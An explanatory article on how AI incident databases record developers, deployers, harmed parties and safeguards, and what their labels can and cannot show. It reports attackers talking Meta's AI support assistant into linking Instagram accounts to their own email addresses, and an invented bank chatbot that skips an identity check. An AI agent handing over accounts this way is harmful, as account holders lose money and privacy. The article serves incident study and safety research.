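# How AI incident datasets record responsibility, and what they can show about failed safeguards

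## What does an incident record say about who was responsible?

An AI incident dataset records events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Researchers, regulators and companies use these datasets to see what goes wrong once AI systems are in use, and who was involved. Three public collections try to cover every field. Editors at the AI Incident Database review cases submitted by the public. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on human curators. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to pick cases out of the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the three and found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor alone.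 Smaller registries cover single sectors, such as road vehicles or medical devices.

Most of these collections record names by role. The developer is whoever built, trained or supplied the AI system; the EU AI Act has a related legal term, "provider". The deployer is whoever used the system in the setting where the harm arose. The harmed party is the person, group, institution or interest that suffered the harm or nearly did. Databases and laws differ on the boundaries of these roles, especially on whether an attacker or a private user counts as a deployer.

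They also define an incident differently. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The AI Incident Database counts some near misses as full incidents. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. This qualifies as an incident, but it usually wouldn't if the robot detected the fault and shut itself down. Safeguards that work as designed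 will therefore seldom appear in the database, which makes it difficult to learn from it which safeguards work.

### From news report to label

An incident record starts with a source report, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing or a regulator's notice. Someone has to decide whether the report describes a new event or one already in the database. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), the founding paper of the AI Incident Database, gives the example of incident 3, which grouped 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes. Writers disagreed over how much technology and people had each contributed to the crashes, and McGregor wanted the record to keep both views.

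The editors then write a title and a summary of around 500 characters. The next step is coding, which means assigning fixed labels to the record according to written rules: a company in the developer field, a group of people in the harmed-party field, a type of system, a type of harm. In the OECD monitor, language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, then write the summary and assign the labels based on three articles per event. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles report.

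Every step loses information. Readers can recover some of it from the attached articles, but not by counting rows in the downloadable table of labels, where much of the quantitative work on AI incidents begins.

### The aviation model

McGregor took the idea from aviation, where airlines and authorities keep shared records of accidents and near-accidents that engineers consult. McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 and credits part of it to recording and studying failures. He names product managers, risk officers and engineers as the users of an AI version. For instance, someone designing a video recommender for children could look up the time YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos and write requirements to prevent a repeat.

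A second model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly known software weakness a number so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. McGregor could copy the numbering, but he could not copy the investigations behind the database of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), where each entry rests on flight data and an expert inquiry into both the machine and the people. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that AI databases span many industries and have no such inquiries to draw on. They depend on what the trade and news media have already published. Several critics it cites argue that media reports lack the technical detail a developer would need to avoid the same mistake.

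The database's editors tried to fill the gap by collecting statements from developers and deployers. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the data in March 2025, only 5.8% of the incidents added since that effort began had such a statement. The better-documented incidents are mostly transport accidents that a public body later investigated. New reporting laws may not help outsiders much either. The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with high-risk systems to national authorities, but *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the authorities have no mandate to publish the reports.

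The international standard for aviation investigations, *Annex 13* (2024) from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, makes prevention their sole objective and rules out apportioning blame or liability. The US regulation on the NTSB, reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, has a similar exclusion. An investigator can therefore write that a pilot's action contributed to a crash without blaming the pilot.

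### Three meanings of "responsible"

That rule makes sense only if causing an accident differs from being liable or to blame for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the differences, building on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

A person is causally responsible for a harm if they were a cause of it, though perhaps not the only or most important one. The suggested test is whether their conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. Many people can meet this test for the same event.

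Legal liability and blame both require more than causing harm. In negligence, the usual route to liability in common-law countries, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. On this account, a person is to blame only if they caused the harm, could have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a standard of care that others were entitled to expect. Someone can be liable without being to blame, as when an employer who did nothing blameworthy owes damages for an employee's wrong.

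The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018, shows that a company can be among the causes of a death without being criminally liable for it. Only the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, was held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but they also point to well-documented engineering failures at Uber, which prosecutors did not charge.

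The AI Incident Database's editors say they record responsibility only in the causal sense, and only as an allegation. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and if not, they call the system "implicated". Atherton and McGregor say this does not mean the system was solely responsible, unlawful or defective. The OECD's phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" is also causal, and so is the AIAAIC definition that Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) quote in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. But the OECD's list of harms includes breaches of legal obligations, so a record can still contain a legal judgment. A language model may apply that label to a news story long before any court has ruled.

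The causal test applies to the system, but the names in the record belong to people and organisations. A developer label establishes that a company built the system, but not that anything the company did while building it contributed to the harm. The labels are closer to a fourth sense in Porter and colleagues' scheme, role-responsibility, which means the tasks and duties that go with a position, though the record gives only the position. Older wording encouraged confusion between these senses. Richards and colleagues quote an earlier guide that defined developers and deployers as those "responsible for" producing the system or for the system in use. The 2026 definitions of the two fields do not use the word "responsible".

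### Four levels of description

An invented case shows what else a record might contain. A bank uses a customer-support chatbot, AskBank 3.2, which it bought from a software supplier. A thief opens a chat, gives a customer's name and claims to have lost access to the email address on file. The chatbot adds a new email address to the customer's account and sends a password reset there, and the thief empties the account.

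Allmendinger and colleagues describe an April 2026 incident in which attackers took over Instagram accounts by prompting Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses.

In the invented case, the supplier is the developer, the bank is the deployer and the customer is the harmed party. All three labels are correct, but they contain no information about what went wrong. To explain that, someone has to describe the system at one of four levels.

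| Level | Entry for the invented case | Comparison it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Technology class | Chatbot | Chatbots against other types of system |
| Product and version | AskBank 3.2 | This version against earlier ones or rival products |
| Design choice | The chatbot can change the email address on an account and reset its password | Chatbots with that power against chatbots without it |
| Safeguard | The chatbot should send a code to the old address, but skips this if the user reports losing access | Identity checks with a way round them against checks without one |

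These descriptions differ in the kind of information they give as well as in how specific they are. "AskBank 3.2" is more specific than "chatbot", but a reader who doesn't know the product learns nothing from the name about password resets. Different products can also share a design choice. Chatbots from a dozen suppliers might all have the same power over accounts. Version numbers matter as well, because a product can change a great deal while keeping the same brand name, as Atherton and McGregor warn.

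The lower two levels can also hold information about responsibility that the role labels don't. The supplier may have shipped the chatbot with password resets switched on, or it may have shipped them switched off, with a warning, and the bank then turned them on to save money on call centres. The developer and deployer fields would be the same in both cases.

### Granularity, accuracy, missingness and agreement

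A field in a record can be coarse, inaccurate or empty, and these problems have different remedies. Granularity is how finely the coding scheme divides cases. "Chatbot" is a coarse but accurate entry for the bank's system. If a coder writes "AskBank 3.1" when the bank was running 3.2, the entry is fine-grained and wrong. Missingness is the share of records in which a field is empty or unknown.

A blank can mean several things. The bank may have had no identity check, it may have had one that no journalist found out about, or the articles may describe the check but nobody coded them. The last is common. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database held more than 750 incidents, of which 188 had labels from the scheme for technical causes of failure.

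Findings can depend on how finely risks are categorized. Allmendinger and colleagues checked, for 1,901 incidents, whether the companies involved had disclosed that type of risk to investors, before or after the incident. When they sorted risks into 24 types, 98% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem or to democratic processes, had no matching disclosure. When they used seven broad domains, the figure fell to 58%. The disclosures were the same, but under the broad domains a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers counted as a warning about harm to the information ecosystem.

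Then there is the question of whether two people coding the same record would choose the same label. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) give an example in which two obstetricians each sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so if each had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 52% (0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55). Kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

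The correction matters most for rare labels, and "safeguard failed" might well be one. Suppose two coders each mark five of the same 100 records as safeguard failures, but only one record is on both lists. They agree on 92% of the records, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. Even a high kappa shows only that coders are consistent, not that they are correct, since two coders who rely on the same mistaken article can agree perfectly.

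### The claim about broad types

One could argue that if records name only the class of technology, nobody can learn from them which designs or safeguards fail. A thousand records marked "chatbot" would group the bank's system with chatbots that have no power over any account, and counting them would not separate the two kinds. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a collection that responds to a similar worry about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through software tools. Its coding scheme requires fields for how the failure came about and what controls were in place, and treats a field as missing where the sources do not support an entry.

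The claim is plausible, but it treats three obstacles as one, and each needs a different fix. If the articles about the bank cover the chatbot's ability to reset passwords, but the database has no field for it, the coding is too coarse and a new field would solve the problem. If no article covers it, a new field would stay empty, and the database needs better sources. Paeth and colleagues found this problem with autonomous vehicles, where many reports lack technical details that would distinguish one crash from another.

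Even if every record were complete and 40 of them described chatbots that could reset passwords, that wouldn't show that the design is more dangerous than the alternatives, because nobody knows how many such chatbots ran for years without trouble. Comparing the designs requires a measure of exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. Without one, Mengesha and colleagues argue, a raw count mixes the rate of harm with the scale of use and people's readiness to report. Aviation accidents can be divided by passenger miles, but most AI systems have no public figure for exposure.

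## How does the AI Incident Database name developers, deployers and harmed parties?

The worry about broad types applies only partly to the AI Incident Database, because under its current rules, editors should name the product as well as its class. Atherton and McGregor set out these rules in October 2026, in Version 2 of the database's guide for editors. The rules are defaults, and an editor may depart from one that would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence. Most of the records are older than Version 2, though. By March 2026 the database held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

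### The four core fields

Each record has four core fields for the parties and technology involved: developer, deployer, harmed parties and implicated systems. The implicated systems field lists products, models and classes of system, along with things like vehicles, social platforms and office workflows that played a part in the event.

Editors should usually enter both a specific name and a reusable class. The name makes the record precise, and the class lets researchers compare it with others. Waymo goes in together with "automated driving system developers", for instance, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell with "law firms". For the invented case of the bank's chatbot, the entries might look like this:

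| Field | Specific entry | Class entry |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The software supplier | Chatbot developers |
| Deployer | The bank | Banks |
| Harmed parties | None, as the customer is a private person | Bank customers |
| Implicated systems | AskBank | Chatbots |

A party's class should describe what it did in the incident. If a chatbot company used hiring software it had bought to reject job applicants, it would be classed as an employer, not as a chatbot developer.

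Editors describe harmed parties by class and add a name only if it materially improves the record. For example, a pensioner who lost money to a voice-cloning scam is recorded under "elderly scam victims", while a politician shown in a deepfake can be named. The field also accepts entries that aren't people, such as courts, "privacy", "environmental quality" and "epistemic integrity", which means the ability of an audience or institution to know and check what is true. A count of harmed parties can therefore combine individuals, groups and abstract interests.

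### When the name is unknown

Sources often leave out who built or ran a system. Many older records have a tag such as "unknown" in these cases, and Atherton and McGregor make replacing those tags a priority. The editor enters a role, such as "scammers" or "generative AI developers", if the source supports one, and names nobody if even the role is uncertain.

The guide bars editors from guessing the developer. They can't use a law firm's client list, the visual style of an image or a product's popularity to infer that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was involved. When a lawyer files a brief with invented citations and doesn't disclose the AI tool used, the record can list a class such as "AI-assisted legal drafting systems", but not a specific developer.

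This keeps unsupported accusations out of the data, but it makes counts per developer hard to interpret. A company whose products journalists and courts often name will have a higher count than one whose products usually go unmentioned, even if the products are equally safe.

Placeholder names also make it harder to measure how much data is missing. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes the core fields as reliably filled in nearly all records, but a filled field may contain very little information. Richards and colleagues give the example of "unknown-hacker", a deployer tag that they counted as unknown. As editors remove such tags, more data could appear to be missing even though the database has lost no information.

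### Who counts as a deployer?

The deployer field covers anyone who selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system. This includes employers, agencies and law firms, but also ordinary users, attackers and people who make deepfakes. The thief in the bank case intentionally used the chatbot, so an editor could list both the thief and the bank as deployers. Only their class labels would then indicate which of them ran the system and which abused it.

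*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) instead treats users as a third role, separate from developers and deployers. If OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the insurer's customers are the users. Hoffmann uses this role to distinguish misuse, where only the user intends harm, from harm by design, where the developer also intends it. The two call for different remedies, but they can be difficult to tell apart in practice because outsiders generally can't find out which model a harmful product runs on.

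Allmendinger and colleagues took their definitions from the EU AI Act, under which someone who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer. They had a language model identify the companies again from the records and the cited articles, rather than rely on the databases' labels. Suppose a pupil uses an app to make fake nude pictures of a classmate. In the AI Incident Database the pupil is a deployer, at least under a class label such as "deepfake creators", but under the Act's definition the incident may have no deployer. Anyone studying the legal duties of deployers therefore can't simply take the names from the database's deployer field.

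The developer field has a similar problem. If AskBank's supplier built the product on another company's language model, both companies fit the definition of a developer, but the record has no place to show which of them made which part.

### One registry for all four fields

All four fields draw on the same registry of entities, which can include companies, courts, groups of victims, products such as ChatGPT and classes such as "chatbots". An entity's role in an incident depends on the field in which an editor places it. The shared registry makes searching convenient, but it also allows mistakes. Some older records have a product in the developer or deployer field because it was available in the registry.

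Duplicates are another source of error. A tool suggests pairs of entries with similar names, and editors can merge them but cannot undo a merge through the ordinary interface. Atherton and McGregor warn that two similar names may belong to a company and its product, or to a parent company and its subsidiary. Even a correct merge changes the counts, so a company's total can go up without any new incident. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date they downloaded the data.

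The same caution applies to the page that the website generates for each entity. The page lists other entities as "related", mostly because they appear in at least one of the same incidents. For example, a court and a chatbot maker might be "related" because a lawyer used the chatbot to write a faulty brief. According to the guide, a high number of incidents may reflect a broad range of products, frequent use of a class label or past overtagging, and does not necessarily measure culpability or comparative safety.

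### No field for version, configuration or safeguard

None of the four core fields is for a version number, a configuration or a safeguard. In the bank's record, AskBank would probably appear without the "3.2". An editor could perhaps create an entry for the version, but the rules don't require one, and their examples of specific systems, such as ChatGPT and Waymo Driver, have no version numbers. There is also no field for the chatbot's ability to change an email address or for the identity check it skipped.

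Some of this information can still be recorded as prose in the summary, whose template has a slot for the mechanism, meaning what the system did. For AI agents, editors should describe the authority the system exercised, such as deleting files or changing an account. A good summary of the bank case would therefore mention that the chatbot changed the customer's email address, and perhaps that it did so without a check. But a researcher looking for all such cases would have to search or read the summaries, and different editors may have described the same mechanism in different words.

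Editors can also attach responses to an incident, such as suspending a feature or adding access restrictions or review controls. If the bank switched off password resets after the theft, that would be only weak evidence about which design choice mattered, because a company may switch off whatever looks worst in the press.

Editors have to compare causes only when deciding whether to mark an incident as a "variant" of an earlier one. A variant involves the same system, substantially similar causes and substantially similar harms. If the system is unknown in either case, or the mechanism differs a lot, editors should usually call the two incidents "related" instead. A variant link is therefore evidence that an editor thought two incidents had similar causes, although no core field records those causes.

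So the database is more specific than the claim about broad types suggests, but mostly about individual products. A researcher could look up all the incidents involving AskBank, but it would be much harder to find every chatbot with power over accounts.

### Older records

Even the product names are incomplete. New records should have labels for both a specific system and a class of system wherever the evidence supports them, but an editor who opens an old record for another reason doesn't have to research missing labels. Atherton and McGregor want editors to fill these gaps when the evidence is already clear, when the edit concerns the system anyway, or as part of a planned audit. Their suggested order for audits puts missing system labels fifth out of six, after problems such as duplicate entries and outdated terms.

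If the number of records labelled "chatbots" rises from one year to the next, chatbots may have caused more harm, or editors may have used the label more consistently. The lack of a label on an old record is weak evidence that no chatbot was involved.

Product names can also drop out when other people reuse the data. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses a version of the data from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with 44,940 severity ratings at 30 per incident, or 1,498 incidents. It mentions columns for the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties, but none for the implicated system. Richards and colleagues' list of the key fields in the March 2025 download doesn't include a system field either.

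### Where one incident ends and the next begins

Counts of developers and deployers also depend on how editors divide events into records. Paeth and colleagues, who include several of the database's editors, list the Dutch childcare benefits scandal among the cases that gave them the most trouble. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Outsiders don't know exactly when the harmful parts of the algorithm came into use, and it is hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The database has a single record for the whole affair, but one could argue for a separate record for each family, which would raise the deployer's count from one to thousands.

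Disinformation campaigns raise the same question, because journalists often report them as one long story. Version 2 allows editors to keep separate records of the campaign and a single event within it, if the event is independently documented and useful to look up. This makes the event easier to find, but the same deployer then appears twice for overlapping harm.

Some incidents have no identifiable victim. In one, YouTube's algorithm allegedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the election's result. Paeth and colleagues are unsure whether these people count as harmed, though they see a considerable danger to society. They include such cases and say they are perhaps the hardest to compare with others.

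Paeth and colleagues also separate unavailable facts from unattainable ones. An unavailable fact is one that somebody knows but the editors don't, such as how a company configured its system. A fact is unattainable if nobody can recover it, perhaps because the system didn't keep adequate logs or someone destroyed them. A developer may also not know how its customers adapted the product. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect some information to be missing even where the law requires reporting.

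The distinction matters for any proposal to add a safeguard field. In the bank case, the rule that let the thief skip the identity check is probably written down, and the bank could disclose it. But if neither company kept the chat, nobody may ever know what the thief typed to trigger the rule.

### CSET's added labels

Outside groups can add their own labels to the database's records. They remain responsible for these labels, according to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*. One of the three labelling schemes, called Goals, Methods and Failures, covers technical causes. The other two cover harm and risk, and the older one comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

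CSET's early scheme, which it applied to about 100 incidents, had a field for responsibility. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines the "party responsible for AI system" as up to three parties that had operational control over the system, or over those who did. This is closer to a deployer than to a party at fault. A separate field recorded the developer. Google was named most often in both fields, as developer in 18 incidents and as responsible party in 19.

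The same scheme had a field for causes within the AI system, with three main options. "Specification" (45 incidents) meant that the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator really wanted. "Robustness" (35) meant that it became unsafe because of its surroundings or inputs. "Assurance" (16) meant that people could not adequately monitor or control it. The cause was unknown or unclear in another 22, and an incident could have more than one label. The bank's chatbot arguably failed on specification, because nobody wanted it to give accounts to thieves, and on robustness, because it could not cope with a false story. But neither label would lead a reader to the rule about lost email addresses.

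*Adding structure to AI Harm* introduced CSET's second scheme in 2023. The scheme focuses on whether an AI harm occurred, which requires an entity that experienced a harm, or a potential harm, directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. For tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, the entity must be specific and potentially identifiable, like a patient who received a wrong diagnosis. For intangible harm, such as discrimination, a describable group is enough, like the people whose Black-identifying names brought up more adverts for criminal record checks when searched on Google.

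People may disagree about whether a harm occurred at all. CSET discusses a Scottish football club whose AI-powered camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience for the fans, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than tangible ones, and Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them. Of the 82 annotated incidents in information and communication on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, 59 met CSET's stricter definition of AI harm.

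The second scheme also records the organisations responsible for development and deployment, and the system's level of autonomy. At the first of three levels, the system acts without simultaneous human oversight. At the second, a person watches and can override it in real time, and at the third, the system only advises a person, who makes the decision. The autonomy level is the closest CSET's labels come to recording a safeguard. It can show that a person was in a position to intervene, but not whether that person had enough time or information to do so.

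CSET's annotations also include a free-text description of the system and a field for the AI's technical methods. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, annotators will probably lack the information for the methods field and should then enter "unclear".

CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then discontinued the work without giving a reason in its public notes on the project. The total is about a fifth of the incidents the database held in March 2026. Hoffmann says CSET did not choose the first 200 or so at random, so percentages based on them may not hold even for the rest of the database. Hoffmann used these cases to work out how AI harms come about, then checked the resulting categories against a random sample of 200 incidents.

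### MIT's "AI, human or other"

The third scheme covers far more incidents but records less about who was involved. It comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks that researchers gathered from published sources. Its "entity" field gives the main cause of the risk as "AI", "human" or "other". On the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, 699 incidents (about 71%) have the label "AI", 281 (about 28%) have "human" and 8 (about 1%) have "other".

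"Human" covers a developer who chose poor training data, a developer with malicious aims and a person who used the system improperly, so it merges the roles that the database's own fields separate. "AI" means the risk came from the system's own decisions or actions. It identifies no person or organisation, even though someone built the system and someone deployed it. In the bank case, a coder could choose "AI" because the chatbot sent the password reset, or "human" because the thief lied to the chatbot.

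In a second field, "intent", 416 incidents are labelled "intentional", meaning that the outcome was an expected result of pursuing some goal. Each incident has one label per field, and only 289 have an entity other than "AI", so at least 127 have the odd combination of "intentional" and "AI". Perhaps in many of these cases a person intended the outcome and the system carried it out, but the two labels don't show whether that happened.

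A language model assigned all these labels. According to Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the model first summarises the reports and chooses the risk labels, then rates the severity of each harm in a separate step. The classification tool stores a short justification for every decision so that people can investigate mistakes. In spot checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. Mylius gives no such figure for the entity label and advises readers to treat the patterns as illustrative. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* still relies on a language model, and now rates each incident on 13 categories of harm.

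MIT adds its labels to the database's names without replacing them, so a researcher can still look up the developer of a system labelled "AI". But a chart based on the entity label alone would make machines look mainly responsible for most AI incidents, largely because the label has only three options.

### What the role labels can teach

Richards and colleagues accept that the database falls short of its original aim of helping engineers avoid each other's mistakes, but argue that it is valuable for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers behave after an AI system has caused harm. In March 2025 they downloaded 962 incidents with 4,743 reports and sorted the incidents by what the developer and deployer fields contained.

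The developer and deployer were both known in 71.5% of incidents and both unknown in 9.4%, so only one was known in about 19%. Of the incidents where both were unknown, 80% involved deepfakes. The developer and deployer were the same in almost 45% of all incidents, which leaves about 27% where they were known and different. Large technology companies were involved in 35% of all incidents, and in 68% of those where one organisation had both roles.

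The harmed-party field was less useful because submitters had made up their own tags from the articles. Two of the researchers therefore sorted the incidents into new groups, which can overlap, and checked each other's work. The largest group, at 39%, was members of the public, meaning people harmed during ordinary civic activities they couldn't opt out of, such as walking down a street or crossing a border. Users of the system followed at 35% and vulnerable people at 34%. Another group, "participants", encountered an AI system while doing something else, such as applying for a job. For this group, the developer was a third party 25% of the time and unidentifiable 32% of the time, which may make it harder to know whom to complain to.

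The editors began collecting statements from developers and deployers in 2023, which had produced 163 reports tagged "response" across 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues reviewed all 638 reports attached to those incidents and concluded that only five of the tagged reports (3%) met the database's own definition of a response. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another came from the operator of a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. None of the five had enough technical detail for other developers to learn from.

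The other tagged reports contained companies' comments to journalists or regulators, or reactions from victims, schools and politicians. For example, after pupils circulated AI-generated nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school, the record included a letter from a parent, the school's reaction, a police investigation and plans for new state and federal laws.

Incidents did not seem to draw more responses when the responsible parties were known. Those with a single developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with tagged responses. Those where both were unknown made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with tagged responses. The response may also depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay, which harmed users, but launched a formal probe within a month when a later incident harmed an organisation. Richards and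 colleagues also found no response from a large technology company in cases where another business had deployed its language model.

These findings are suggestive at best. Of 48 incidents, 33% is about 16 and 29% is about 14, and the comparison between users and organisations rests on very few cases. If nobody knows who the developer or deployer was, a tagged "response" will mostly come from someone else, so the 29% is stronger evidence of public anger than of anyone accepting responsibility. The researchers similarly read it as a sign that people demand action when there is nobody to hold to account. They make no claims about AI harms in general. Most of the reports are in English, and a few prolific submitters have shaped the collection. For instance, seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, and the researchers suspect this focus partly reflects the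 interests of a small team of editors.

Still, the study shows that coarse codes can be useful. "Same developer and deployer" is broad enough to group a Tesla crash with a TikTok recommendation. That breadth made it possible to ask whether companies that deploy the systems they develop respond less often than others. A narrower code, such as one for the type of braking system, would not have helped answer that question.

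It is a much weaker reply to the claim that broad labels hide which safeguards fail. The researchers used the role labels to choose which incidents to compare, but they learned most of what they found about the responses by reading the reports. In the bank's case, their method could show whether the supplier or the bank ever answered the customer, and whether a regulator had to force them to. It couldn't show whether identity checks with a way round them fail more often than checks without one.

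The responses occasionally reveal a design choice. In one incident, a system for predicting sepsis in hospital patients made far more errors than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. The company may well have been shifting the blame, as Richards and colleagues suggest, but the reply also shows that hospitals could configure the system, a fact that the developer and deployer fields cannot record.

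## How do AIAAIC and the OECD monitor name them, and do coders agree?

The Instagram takeovers that began in April 2026 closely resemble the invented theft from the bank. Attackers had Meta's AI support assistant link accounts to new email addresses. The assistant, which Meta introduced in March, could "resolve account issues from start to finish", including resetting passwords, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram Accounts* connects the hackers' claims with takeovers of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, Sephora and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password*, from the consumer site All About Cookies, puts the total at more than 20,000 accounts between 17 April and 31 May.

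The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1510* lists Meta as a developer, along with the classes "chatbot developers" and "large language model developers". It lists Meta, Instagram and "hackers" as deployers. Hackers are included because the database gives that role to anyone who intentionally used the system. Meta owns Instagram, so the same company appears twice in the field. The eight harmed parties include "Instagram users", Sephora and "privacy".

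The record also lists nine implicated systems. One is "chatbots". Another, "automated account recovery systems", is more useful to an engineer because it groups the case with other software that controls who gets back into a locked account, whether or not that software can chat. This label comes close to naming the design choice. But the database's rules require only a reusable class, so an editor could have listed only "chatbots" and still followed them.

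### AIAAIC's fields

AIAAIC used to record responsible parties in much less detail. Turri and Dzombak's *Why We Need to Know More*, first presented in 2022, compares the fields of several incident collections. AIAAIC had a single field for responsible parties, "Operator(s)". The AI Incident Database had three, including the developer and the "party responsible for AI system" from CSET's early scheme.

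A single operator field works for the Instagram case, because Meta both built and ran the assistant. In the bank's case, the bank is the operator, and there is no field for the software supplier. If AIAAIC's cases resembled those in the AI Incident Database, the old field left out a known party in roughly a quarter of them.

AIAAIC seems to have separated the two roles since then. In 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues used written coding rules that forbid copying "the databases' deployer and developer fields", which follow other definitions. The OECD monitor has no such fields, so the rule presumably covers AIAAIC as well as the AI Incident Database. The rules also warn against the databases' purpose fields. In cases of misuse, these often record what the misuser wanted to achieve, but a designer would need to know what the product was for. If a voice generator's purpose is recorded as "fraud",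 for example, a reader can't tell whether it was a general product or one built for criminals.

AIAAIC also has a broader scope than the other two collections. It says it covers "incidents and controversies" related to AI, algorithms and automation. A controversy may involve no demonstrated harm, and an algorithm may be a simple formula that few people would call AI. Counting its entries together with the AI Incident Database's therefore mixes different kinds of event, even where both use the word "deployer".

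### What 202 recoded cases added

AIAAIC's labels gave too little information for researchers who wanted to know why incidents happened. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) therefore presents a new coding scheme, based on 202 AIAAIC privacy and ethics cases from 2023 and 2024. The scheme has 13 incident types across four stages of an AI system's life, and separate categories for causes, responsible entities, sources of disclosure and effects.

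The stages matter because a system can go wrong long before deployment. A company may plan a harmful use, prepare poor data, train a faulty model or release a sound model in the wrong setting. The researchers criticise schemes that only divide incidents into pre- and post-deployment. They also find the MIT repository's categories, "AI, human or other", too broad. Their own list of responsible entities covers algorithms, malicious people, companies and governments.

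For Meta's assistant, coders using this scheme could probably record both that attackers abused the assistant and that an organisation had decided to let it change accounts. The names alone don't show either cause. Readers could then look for other incidents that began with a similar company decision, whatever the technology.

The researchers conclude that poor organisational decisions and breaches of the law caused many of the incidents, and that few incidents led to legal action or corrective measures. But they chose cases under government investigation or public criticism as well as cases of confirmed harm. This selection would bring in many alleged breaches of the law even if such breaches were uncommon among AI incidents in general. "Legal non-compliance" is also hard to treat as a cause, because a company can break a data protection rule without the breach producing the harm, and a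 news report of an investigation doesn't establish whether the company broke the rule at all.

The disclosure category shows that developers, adopting companies and governments reported few of the incidents themselves, and the researchers accept that causes inside these organisations are therefore missing or underrepresented. Allmendinger and colleagues found the same reluctance in filings to the US securities regulator, where companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in the sample. The 202-case study's scheme adds a place to record an organisational decision as a cause, but it adds no new evidence about that decision, and most of the existing evidence comes from people who took no part in it.

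### How the OECD monitor turns news into labels

The OECD monitor replaces the human curator with a series of programs. The OECD described the process in a version of its methodology from September 2025:

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an event. The monitor retrieves the events that carry AI-related tags, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car".
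2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem unrelated. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The two models then classify the individual articles in the same way. If an event counts as an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard. If none of the articles describes either, the event drops out.
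4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and assigns the other labels. It works from the top three articles, which must come from different outlets, ranked by each outlet's standing in its own country.
5. The software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them describes the same event. If none does, the monitor creates a new entry.

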